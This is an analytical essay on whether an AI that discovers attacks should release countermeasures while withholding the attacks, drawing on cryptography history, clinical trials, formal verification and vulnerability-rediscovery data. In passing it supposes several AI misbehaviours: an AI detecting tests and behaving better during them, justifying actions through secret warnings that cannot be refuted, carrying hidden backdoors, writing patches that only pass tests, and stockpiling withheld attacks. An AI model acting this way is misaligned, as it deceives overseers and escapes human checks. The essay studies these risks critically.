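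The best reply is that OpenAI noticed the problem before release. Developers can test copies of an AI in thousands of invented emergencies, including some in which it would gain by lying, and nobody could test NSA this way. This is an advantage, provided the AI doesn't recognise the tests and behave better than it otherwise would.

People also can't refute a warning about a danger that the AI keeps secret. If they take the treatment and no attack follows, the AI can say that the treatment worked, but there would also have been no attack if the warning was false. An AI could use such warnings to justify almost anything. Letting a few trusted people examine the evidence would help, if the secret is safe enough to share with them. People can also limit what they agree to without an explanation. They might accept a vaccine on the AI's word, but refuse to give the AI control of the world's laboratories.

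Relying on unexplained advice may also leave people less able to judge later advice. While drafting the section that covered Dual_EC_DRBG in a guide to choosing among random number generators, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". NIST was depending on the NSA, which had designed the generator, to help assess it.

DES had the opposite effect. George said that it gave outside cryptographers a problem to work on, and that NSA no longer had a monopoly on expertise afterwards. Outsiders could learn from DES because the government had published the whole cipher and withheld only the reasons for its design. An AI could likewise publish a treatment's full composition. But studying DES also helped outsiders rediscover differential cryptanalysis, and the study that made people less dependent on the medical AI could also lead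 them to the poison it was trying to hide.

The last objection is that an AI should not decide alone what humanity may know. The secrecy around DES shows that such a decision can harm the people who aren't told. DES users were protected from the attack, but designers of other ciphers never heard about it. One stated reason for the secrecy was to preserve the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. By 1990 outsiders had used the attack, or ideas close to it, to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. FEAL's designers might have strengthened it if they had known what IBM knew in 1974.

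The public can't vote on whether an AI should reveal a secret without learning the secret, but people can agree in advance on what kinds of knowledge an AI may withhold, for how long, and which officials it must tell. The AI would still have to judge whether a discovery fell under those rules, but it would not write them. The rules would be hardest to follow when an attack was so easy that telling even one official seemed reckless. If the AI made an exception then, it would again be deciding alone, in the case where a mistake would matter most.

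## How can people check a countermeasure they cannot have explained?

People can check some things about a countermeasure without learning which attack it stops. Testing requires the least from the supplier, who only has to provide samples. A formal proof usually also requires the program's code and an exact statement of what the program should do. Human reviewers may have to see the attack itself.

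### Testing the results

Doctors prescribe some medicines that nobody fully understands. The FDA approved levetiracetam for epilepsy in 1999 because trials had shown that it reduced seizures, but researchers didn't identify the brain protein it acts on until 2004. A trial compares people who take a medicine with people who don't, so researchers can run one without knowing how the medicine works.

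Trials are much better at ruling out common harms than rare ones. Suppose 3,000 people take the medical AI's treatment and none of them suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were *r*, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. That falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.1 per cent, so researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, treating a billion people would seriously harm a million of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, about 3 million people would have to take the treatment without serious harm.

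This happened on a smaller scale with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. Its maker withdrew it in 1999, about a year after US approval, because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, too few to distinguish one or two extra cases from chance. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

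A malicious supplier could make the harm much harder to find. If a treatment hurt only people who also took a drug used by one person in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 people would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them, while a billion recipients would include 10,000. No one-year trial, however large, would detect a harm that appeared after five years.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers of an unexplained treatment could similarly draw their doses at random from the stock meant for the public, so that the supplier couldn't prepare special ones for the trial.

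Random sampling may still miss a deliberate flaw in an AI-based detector. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will find.

### Patches that pass their tests

Software testers can easily run millions of trials, but they too can approve a bad fix. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) studied AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. They used a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the human developers' fix. It found such inputs for 29.6 per cent of the patches. When the researchers inspected patches of this kind by hand, 28.6 per cent were certainly wrong, which implies that at least 8 per cent of all the passing patches were wrong.

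Security fixes may do worse. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) covers three AI repair systems and 209 flaws from 20 projects. The basic tests checked that a patched program still worked and that the known attack failed. More than 40 per cent of the patches that passed these tests failed the extra tests that human developers had written for their own fixes. Some of those patches may be different but reasonable repairs, since the developers' tests also included their preferences about how the program should behave.

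Outsiders who received a patch without the attack couldn't run even those basic tests in full.

A fix can be incomplete even when everyone involved understands the problem. OpenSSH, a widely used program for connecting to remote computers, used to process a type of cryptographic key before checking whether the administrator allowed it. Version 10.5 moved the check earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026), Claude then found two ways around the new check, and the developers had to make further changes in version 10.6. Outsiders who didn't know what the first change was for would have struggled to notice either gap.

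### Proving that software follows a rule

Tests can cover only some of a program's possible inputs. If only one 64-bit number triggers a hidden flaw, a computer trying a billion numbers a second could take up to 585 years to find that number. Formal verification avoids the search by proving mathematically that a program follows a rule for every permitted input. Somebody writes the rule as an exact specification, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Users don't need to understand the proof or trust its author, as long as the kernel works.

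Writing such proofs by hand was slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years, and that the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned those tests into specifications for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Each specification required the compiled program to exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input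 under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Claude also found and repaired bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

Proofs of this kind suit asymmetric disclosure well. A supplier could prove that a repaired program never crashes on any permitted input, without revealing the input that used to crash it. This guarantee is also so general that it reveals almost nothing about the original attack. But attackers can still compare the program before and after the repair, so the proof helps people trust a patch but doesn't reduce what the patch reveals.

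The work was too long for anyone to check by reading it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts its length at a billion lines. Mathematicians now face the same problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language whose kernel can check them. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on formal verification at IIT Delhi, complains that examining releases this large takes so much unpaid labour that people often take them at face value.

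In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. So mathematicians could have good reason to believe the result before any of them understood why it was true.

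They still have to trust the checker. Like the software that accepted the forged version of Google's quantum proof, Lean has had exploitable bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in which two ways of running the same code gave different answers, producing a contradiction from which anyone could "prove" anything. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind it within about three hours and the remaining problem within five days. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one version, and a forger would then need a bug in each.

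### The gap between a rule and what people want

A correct proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of names, and its specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain every name from the input, and such requirements are easy to leave out because they seem too obvious to write down.

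The omission can also hide something malicious. A program with a secret password that opens every account could still be proved never to crash, because opening an account isn't a crash. A proof that software followed the Dual_EC_DRBG standard exactly would have confirmed that the software contained the standard's back door.

Specifications also rest on simplified models of the machines that run the software. Anthropic's proofs assume a particular processor design, a modelled version of Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a researcher's test of a verified data-compression program. In 105 million runs, the researcher found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

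Even specialists disagree about what "verified" includes. The company Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in the verified parts of its cryptographic code. Symbolic Software, which was already in a public quarrel with Cryspen, claims in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) to have found three. Keles recommends naming the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

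In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. Their employer sells help with those choices, but independent researchers such as Sundararajan make much the same point. Someone still has to judge whether the formal rule captures what people meant.

The rule that an unexplained countermeasure enforces can also help people find the flaw it guards against. An experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives an idea of how much. Researchers gave old versions of four programs to Claude Mythos 5. The programs contained 21 known logic bugs, which make software break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. With only the code, the model's best method found 11. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke,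 one method found 20 and another found all 21, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

Knowing which rule a patch restores would greatly help defenders, but it would also help an attacker searching unpatched machines. A supplier can publish a general rule, which reveals little but may not cover the flaw being patched, or the exact rule, which reveals much of the secret. The supplier could avoid this choice by proving that the whole program follows a long list of exact rules, including the one the patch restores. That would take far more work, though AI has made it more realistic.

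The medical AI could prove that the factory's control software mixes its treatment correctly, but it would still need trials to show what the treatment does to a human body.

### Proofs about a hidden program

A supplier may want to hide the program as well as the attack. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) combines formal verification with the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. Outsiders see the rule and a commitment to the program, but not the program itself.

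One of their examples is a program that asks another computer for a connection and must not wait forever for a reply. The supplier publishes a certificate that assigns a number to every conceivable state of the program. The number must never rise as the program runs, and it must fall with each further step of waiting. Since it can't fall below zero, the waiting must end. The supplier then proves in zero knowledge that every step of the hidden program obeys these rules.

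So far, the method works only for small systems. In two hours, the general version can handle about 4,000 states, and a version for programs written in a restricted form can handle about 2 million. A program with four bytes of memory can have more than 4 billion states, although the amount of computation the restricted version needs depends on the number of instructions rather than directly on the number of states.

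The zero-knowledge part protects only what the supplier didn't publish. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the published rule and certificate can reveal the program, and in the extreme case determine it completely. They leave open how to choose a rule and certificate that are safe to publish.

Hiding the program is no use for an ordinary patch, because everyone who installs it gets the code. It would suit a detector that runs on a server, such as the system that screens DNA orders. The operators might prove that the hidden detector never blocks anything on an agreed list of harmless sequences. Customers would also need assurance that the server was running the program the operators had committed to.

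### Institutions that can check more

Mathematical proofs can't settle whether a secret threat is real or whether a treatment is worth its risks. Institutions can help people judge both. Here are four arrangements, starting with the one that requires the supplier to reveal least:

| Arrangement | Whom the public must trust | Who else can learn the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Those who monitor the first users | Anyone who can analyse an early sample |
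| Sealed explanation | The custodians | Nobody until the opening date, then everybody |
| Independent re-derivation | The second team or model | The second team or model, if it succeeds |
| Cleared review | The reviewers and whoever picks them | Every reviewer |

**Staged release** limits the damage from a harm that trials miss. Suppose a treatment seriously injures one person in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including a case. If health services then treat 300,000 people and watch them closely, they can expect to see about 30 cases and stop the release, whereas treating a billion people at once would injure about 100,000. The method fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the stages last, or if a malicious AI can trigger it after everyone has taken the treatment.

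Early stages also give attackers a sample while almost nobody is protected. Uptake *u* in the first section's inequality is then close to zero, so any leak makes things worse until later stages raise it. Clinics could give every dose on site and destroy the empty vials, since the Stanford researchers needed only the remnants to sequence the COVID-19 vaccines. Attackers might still learn something from the blood of people who had received a dose.

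**A sealed explanation** lets people hold the supplier to account later. A commitment alone doesn't force the supplier to reveal the text. The supplier could instead encrypt the text and split the key among five custodians, much as SecureDNA does with its keyservers, so that any three could open it even if the other two refused. But unless the custodians had read the text beforehand, it could turn out to be blank.

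The disclosure date is hard to choose. The reasons for the DES tables took 17 years to come out because nobody had set a date for releasing them, but a fixed date can also arrive too soon. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 it had told open-source maintainers about 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for only 629. It publishes the details when its disclosure period ends. Letting custodians postpone disclosure could prevent some harm, but the supplier shouldn't have that power because it could postpone forever.

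**Independent re-derivation** means having another team or model work on the same problem without seeing the first one's answer. If both find the same attack and the second agrees that the treatment blocks it, the warning becomes much more credible. If the second finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret because the second may be less capable. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic ran nine models on its 21 known bugs without supplying the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training, which may have helped them.

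Two models from one developer may share the same mistakes or bad aims, so the one checking the countermeasure should come from a different developer. But a successful check would leave another model, and possibly a rival company, with the secret. To limit that risk, the checking model could run on isolated computers and report only whether it agreed with the first, and the operators would then delete its work.

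Successfully re-deriving the attack is also evidence that others could find it, which raises *p* in the inequality and strengthens the case for releasing the treatment. A failed attempt suggests the secret may be safer but leaves the warning unconfirmed.

**Cleared review** is the best check on whether the threat is real, because the reviewers can examine the attack and the countermeasure together and catch exaggeration as well as malice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports figures compiled by Echo, a software security company. Outside firms examined 1,900 of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported and confirmed about 91 per cent as real. But among 27 with published severity ratings, independent scorers and the software's maintainers agreed with the model's rating on only 13. They lowered the rating for 13 of the others, and kept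 just one of the model's eight "critical" ratings.

That is much worse than the 89 per cent agreement Anthropic had reported from the specialists it hired, though the samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the reviewers knew. The model rated one flaw in a program called Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. A panel that checks an AI's secret therefore needs people who know how the threatened system works in practice, as well as experts on attacks.

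Reviewers are also scarce. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the other 21,119 reported flaws by late May, and Echo points out that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If the supplier chooses which cases reviewers see, their approval may apply only to its best work. A panel could instead choose cases at random, including some where the AI had decided that nothing needed to be kept secret.

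The public can't check the reviewers' reasons, so it has to trust the reviewers instead of the AI, as it had to trust the Senate committee about DES. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints the panel. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic and the US government jointly vet organisations for access to the company's least restricted models. People in other countries might not accept a panel chosen jointly by an AI company and the US government.

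Adding reviewers lowers the chance of a collective mistake but raises the chance of a leak. A reviewer who learned the medical AI's recipe could use it alone, and would remember it for life. The panel might therefore let one or two chemists confirm the attack and give everyone else only the evidence about the treatment.

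## Does withholding fact by fact favour defence over time?

A panel can decide whether to withhold one discovery, but an AI that keeps discovering attacks would need a decision on each of them. Whether these decisions help defenders over time depends largely on whether people get the protection before attackers find what the AI withheld. Bostrom raised the same issue for whole technologies in 2002, when he proposed differential technological development.

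### From technologies to facts

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. His main example was advanced nanotechnology, which might be used to build destructive machines that copy themselves. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons, because a secret is extremely hard to keep when many people share it.

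In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces the idea to the Mohists, a school of thought in ancient China that tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another one, and Sandberg, who was one of the team, gives examples:

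- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, like the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without a code.
- A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's examples include seat belts and airbags.
- A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

A software patch is a safety technology in this sense, and a vaccine is a defensive one. The medical AI could also design a cheaper and better substitute for one of the materials in its poison. Manufacturers might then gradually stop selling the original for ordinary commercial reasons. That would reveal very little, but it could take many years.

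Facts are harder to control than technologies. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. A fact needs no facilities and is easy to copy. Nobody can undo the publication of a fact the way a government can close a factory.

Facts also combine in ways that are hard to foresee. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, mention a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a missing formula in a chemistry magazine. The magazine's editors could hardly have known which formula he lacked.

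A fact that helps attackers at first can later help defenders. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could exploit poor-quality prints to get past US border checks. They also found a remedy, scanning more fingers when the prints were poor. The data could have helped a terrorist before the remedy, but would be much less useful afterwards. Wein and Baveja could not have found the remedy without the data.

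### A race between discovery and protection

Suppose an AI releases a countermeasure and withholds the attack. Protection spreads evenly until it reaches everyone after *T* months. Attackers don't know the secret at first, but discover it at an average rate of λ (lambda) per month. If they discover it after *t* months, the unprotected share of people is 1 − *t*/*T*, or zero if *t* is longer than *T*. Averaging over all possible discovery times gives the expected unprotected share:

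1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

Here are three examples:

| Release | λ per month | *T* in months | λ*T* | Expected unprotected share at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| The release leaks | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 68% |
| Same leak, faster rollout | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 21% |

The result depends only on the product λ*T*. A leak that makes attackers five times faster does no net harm if the discloser can also protect people five times faster, in about five weeks instead of six months. When λ*T* is small, the unprotected share is about λ*T*/2, so halving either λ or *T* roughly halves that share.

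This can make a revealing countermeasure better than one that reveals nothing. Suppose better ventilation would reveal nothing, leaving λ at 0.1, but refitting every building would take five years. On average, 83 per cent of people would still be unprotected when attackers found the secret. The leaky treatment with a six-month rollout would do better, assuming both measures work equally well once people have them.

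The model assumes that no attacker knows the secret when the rollout begins, so it leaves out attacks that have already started. It counts every unprotected person equally, although the last people to get a treatment may be in most danger, and a single early attack could be a catastrophe. It also assumes that protection eventually reaches everyone, which some defences never do. If protection stops at 80 per cent of people, the expected unprotected share in the first example rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and no reduction in leakage or delay can bring it below 20 per cent.

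### How quickly do others find the same flaw?

Nobody can measure λ for an attack that only one AI knows about. The best substitute is data on software flaws, because companies record who reported each flaw. Andy Ozment, a security researcher, examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8 per cent of flaws had more than one credited discoverer.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 2,600 flaws and found that more than one party had independently reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person.

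More than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. So a second party found at least 6 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 13 per cent of the Android flaws in that month, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.07 to 0.14. The first row of the table therefore describes popular software in the 2010s reasonably well.

A 2017 RAND study found much less overlap. Its researchers checked how many flaws in a private stockpile had since become public. CyberScoop puts the share at 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The one-year figure implies a λ of only about 0.005 per month. With a six-month rollout, the expected unprotected share at discovery would be about 1.5 per cent.

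The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted reports from people who were often competing to find flaws in the same few products, sometimes for prize money. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's stockpile was small and possibly unusual. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so its data would miss a spy agency that found the flaw and kept it secret. A leak of NSA hacking tools provides slight evidence about such cases. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, though they warn against concluding much from so few.

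These figures predate the use of AI to hunt for bugs. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, who built the 30-minute React exploit, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. According to The Decoder, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten more discoveries in six weeks would be a λ of about 7 per month. At that rate, a one-month rollout would leave 86 per cent of people unprotected on average when the next person found the flaw, and a one-day rollout would leave 11 per cent.

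That was a single case, but Anand sees it as part of a pattern. He quotes someone who sorts incoming reports, who says that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, many nearly identical reports follow within days. The eleven people who reported the shop's flaw weren't attackers, although he reasonably asks how many others found it and stayed quiet. The shop could have protected all its customers by changing its own server, so *T* could have been a few hours.

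Other developers describe a similar trend without measuring it. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, told fellow open-source developers that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. A later message in the discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), explains that if a second person finds a bug under embargo, an honest finder will send the developers a duplicate report, but a criminal will start attacking while the developers are still keeping the bug secret. The same message complains that worthless AI-written reports have overwhelmed the maintainers of major packages, so the number of reports may overstate the number of real discoveries.

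Better evidence comes from the PHP flaw that two teams found on the same day, and from Google's quantum circuits, which other researchers roughly matched within two months. Both were prominent targets, so a typical secret probably lasts longer. But an AI that assumed RAND's rediscovery rate still holds today would be taking a big risk.

AI can also shorten *T*. Stanley says that maintainers on his projects use AI tools to write fixes. A tenfold rise in λ does no harm if *T* falls to a tenth. That may be achievable for software that updates itself, but it is much less likely for a medicine, because factories and clinics can't speed up as easily as a computer search. Withholding knowledge of attacks could therefore become less effective in biology than in software, even if biological secrets are harder to rediscover today.

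### When secrecy stops being worth it

Once attackers probably know a secret, withholding it mainly hurts defenders. Shapiro and Siegel studied this problem for governments that hold information terrorists could use. Publishing a weakness makes terrorists more likely to learn of it, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed, because more people can work on the defence and the public can press companies to pay for it. If the terrorists probably knew of the weakness already, publishing it does little to inform them.

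They suggest asking how easily an outsider could notice the weakness. If airport explosives swabs missed one kind of explosive, terrorists would need to do substantial research to find out, so the government should keep quiet. But anyone could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol, so discussing that openly would reveal little.

The argument also applies to an attack whose countermeasure is already public. Suppose the medical AI has released its treatment, but people distrust it and only 30 per cent take it. The treatment prevents 90 per cent of the harm for those who take it, so 73 per cent of the total harm remains. Publishing the attack as well might convince 80 per cent of people to take the treatment, which would leave 28 per cent of the harm. But it would also give everyone the attack, so it is worth doing only if the chance that attackers already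 have it is above 28/73, or about 38 per cent.

With a λ of 0.1 per month, that chance passes 38 per cent after about five months. With RAND's rate, it takes eight years. An AI could use this kind of estimate to set a date for reconsidering whether to keep each secret, and move that date earlier if other researchers start publishing related results. The estimate is crude. It makes publication look worse than it is by leaving out attackers who would find the secret later anyway. It also leaves out the time people would need to take the treatment after reading about the attack, which makes publication look better than it is.

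Shapiro and Siegel also examine the case in which both sides are still searching for weaknesses. Publishing general information speeds up both searches and tends to help the side that uses it better. They expect this to be the government, because experts across society can help it, while most terrorist groups have few researchers. A very capable AI would weaken this argument for openness if it could already find and fix weaknesses faster than all those experts. Their help would then add less, and publishing would mainly help attackers catch up.

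But people other than the experts also need information. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 American homeland security officials and industry staff, one local official complained of being unable to get details needed for emergency planning, though "the lack of specific information would not discourage a terrorist". An AI that is better than every expert at finding attacks might still not know what a particular hospital needs to prepare for one.

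### Why scientists warned openly about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to warn publicly against creating mirror bacteria rather than work quietly on a defence. They published the warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria. The scientists feared that it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

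They thought building one was at least ten years away. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells before they concluded that the risk was too great.

Asymmetric disclosure would have achieved little here. Respirators and new drugs might protect some people, but no known countermeasure could protect forests and farmland. The best defence was for laboratories not to build the organism, and scientists were unlikely to abandon promising research without being told why. The people closest to building it meant no harm and published their work, so an open warning reached them directly.

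The warning also disclosed little new information, because scientists had discussed mirror life in print for decades. Nobody could act on the idea soon (λ in the timing model was close to zero), so research funders and governments had years to agree on limits.

Scientists then met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to debate which research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not want to prevent that work. A mirror ribosome, a version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, is a harder case because it could help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror-image molecules. Because the warning was public, critics could challenge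 it, which they couldn't have done if an AI had quietly steered laboratories away from the subject.

It's too early to say whether the warning worked, since nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium. The warning also created an attention hazard, because someone who wants to cause a catastrophe now knows what to look for, much as al-Zawahiri learned from American officials' public worries about biological weapons. If AI cuts the ten years to two, the warning will have helped such people more than the scientists expected.

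The medical AI could not safely follow the scientists' example, because almost anyone could make its poison.

### What a long run of secrets costs

An AI that decides fact by fact will sometimes misjudge one. Sandberg describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in the 1960s studied how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. A capable AI might have seen the connection, but to avoid such mistakes it would also have to foresee how today's facts will combine with future discoveries.

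Withholding fact by fact can also hold back information that would help defence. US health officials tried to stop Wein and Yifan Liu from publishing a 2005 study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The study identified weaknesses that were relatively easy to fix, and the researchers had briefed the government and the industry months earlier. Shapiro and Siegel argue that the objection made sense only if the industry had still not acted, in which case publication could pressure it to act.

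Secrecy can also slow research that has nothing to do with weapons. The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent secret. Sandberg reports that these orders kept technologies out of the public domain, but also reduced the number of later inventions that built on them, even after the government lifted the orders. Shapiro and Siegel add that much scientific information, particularly in biology, doesn't divide neatly into safe and dangerous parts. An AI could compare the danger of each fact with its known uses and still underestimate the total loss, because nobody can list the discoveries that people would have made with the withheld facts.

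A careful AI can't keep an attack secret if a less careful one publishes it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most mistaken member decides for everyone. If ten AIs independently find the same attack and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will publish it. Sandberg points out that the same logic helps when the action is beneficial. If each of the ten has a 30 per cent chance of producing and releasing a good countermeasure, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Independent action therefore makes attacks harder to keep secret, but it also makes a good defence more likely. The AI whose countermeasure reveals the most about the attack may then determine how much attackers learn.

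The most worrying drawback of withholding is the power that secrets give to whoever holds them. An AI that repeatedly releases defences and withholds attacks builds up a private collection of attacks. If it withholds ten a year and others rediscover them at RAND's rate, about 75 will still be secret after ten years. If the rediscovery rate λ is 0.1 per month, only about eight will be. The AI therefore holds the most secret attacks when rediscovery is slow, which is also when withholding works best against outsiders.

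An attack becomes much less useful once everyone has the countermeasure, so a complete rollout would shrink the AI's arsenal of withheld attacks. But few rollouts are complete, and the AI would know better than anyone which people remained unprotected. Someone who stole the AI, or a government that took control of it, would get the whole arsenal at once. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects to steering technology partly because the people who do it have motives other than improving the world. An AI's developer, or the AI itself, could have such motives too.

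The AI could reduce this danger by deleting its record of an attack after testing the countermeasure. There would then be less to steal or misuse, but nobody could test an improved countermeasure against the original attack or later check whether the secrecy had been justified. Deletion might also do little good, since an AI that found the attack once could probably find it again.
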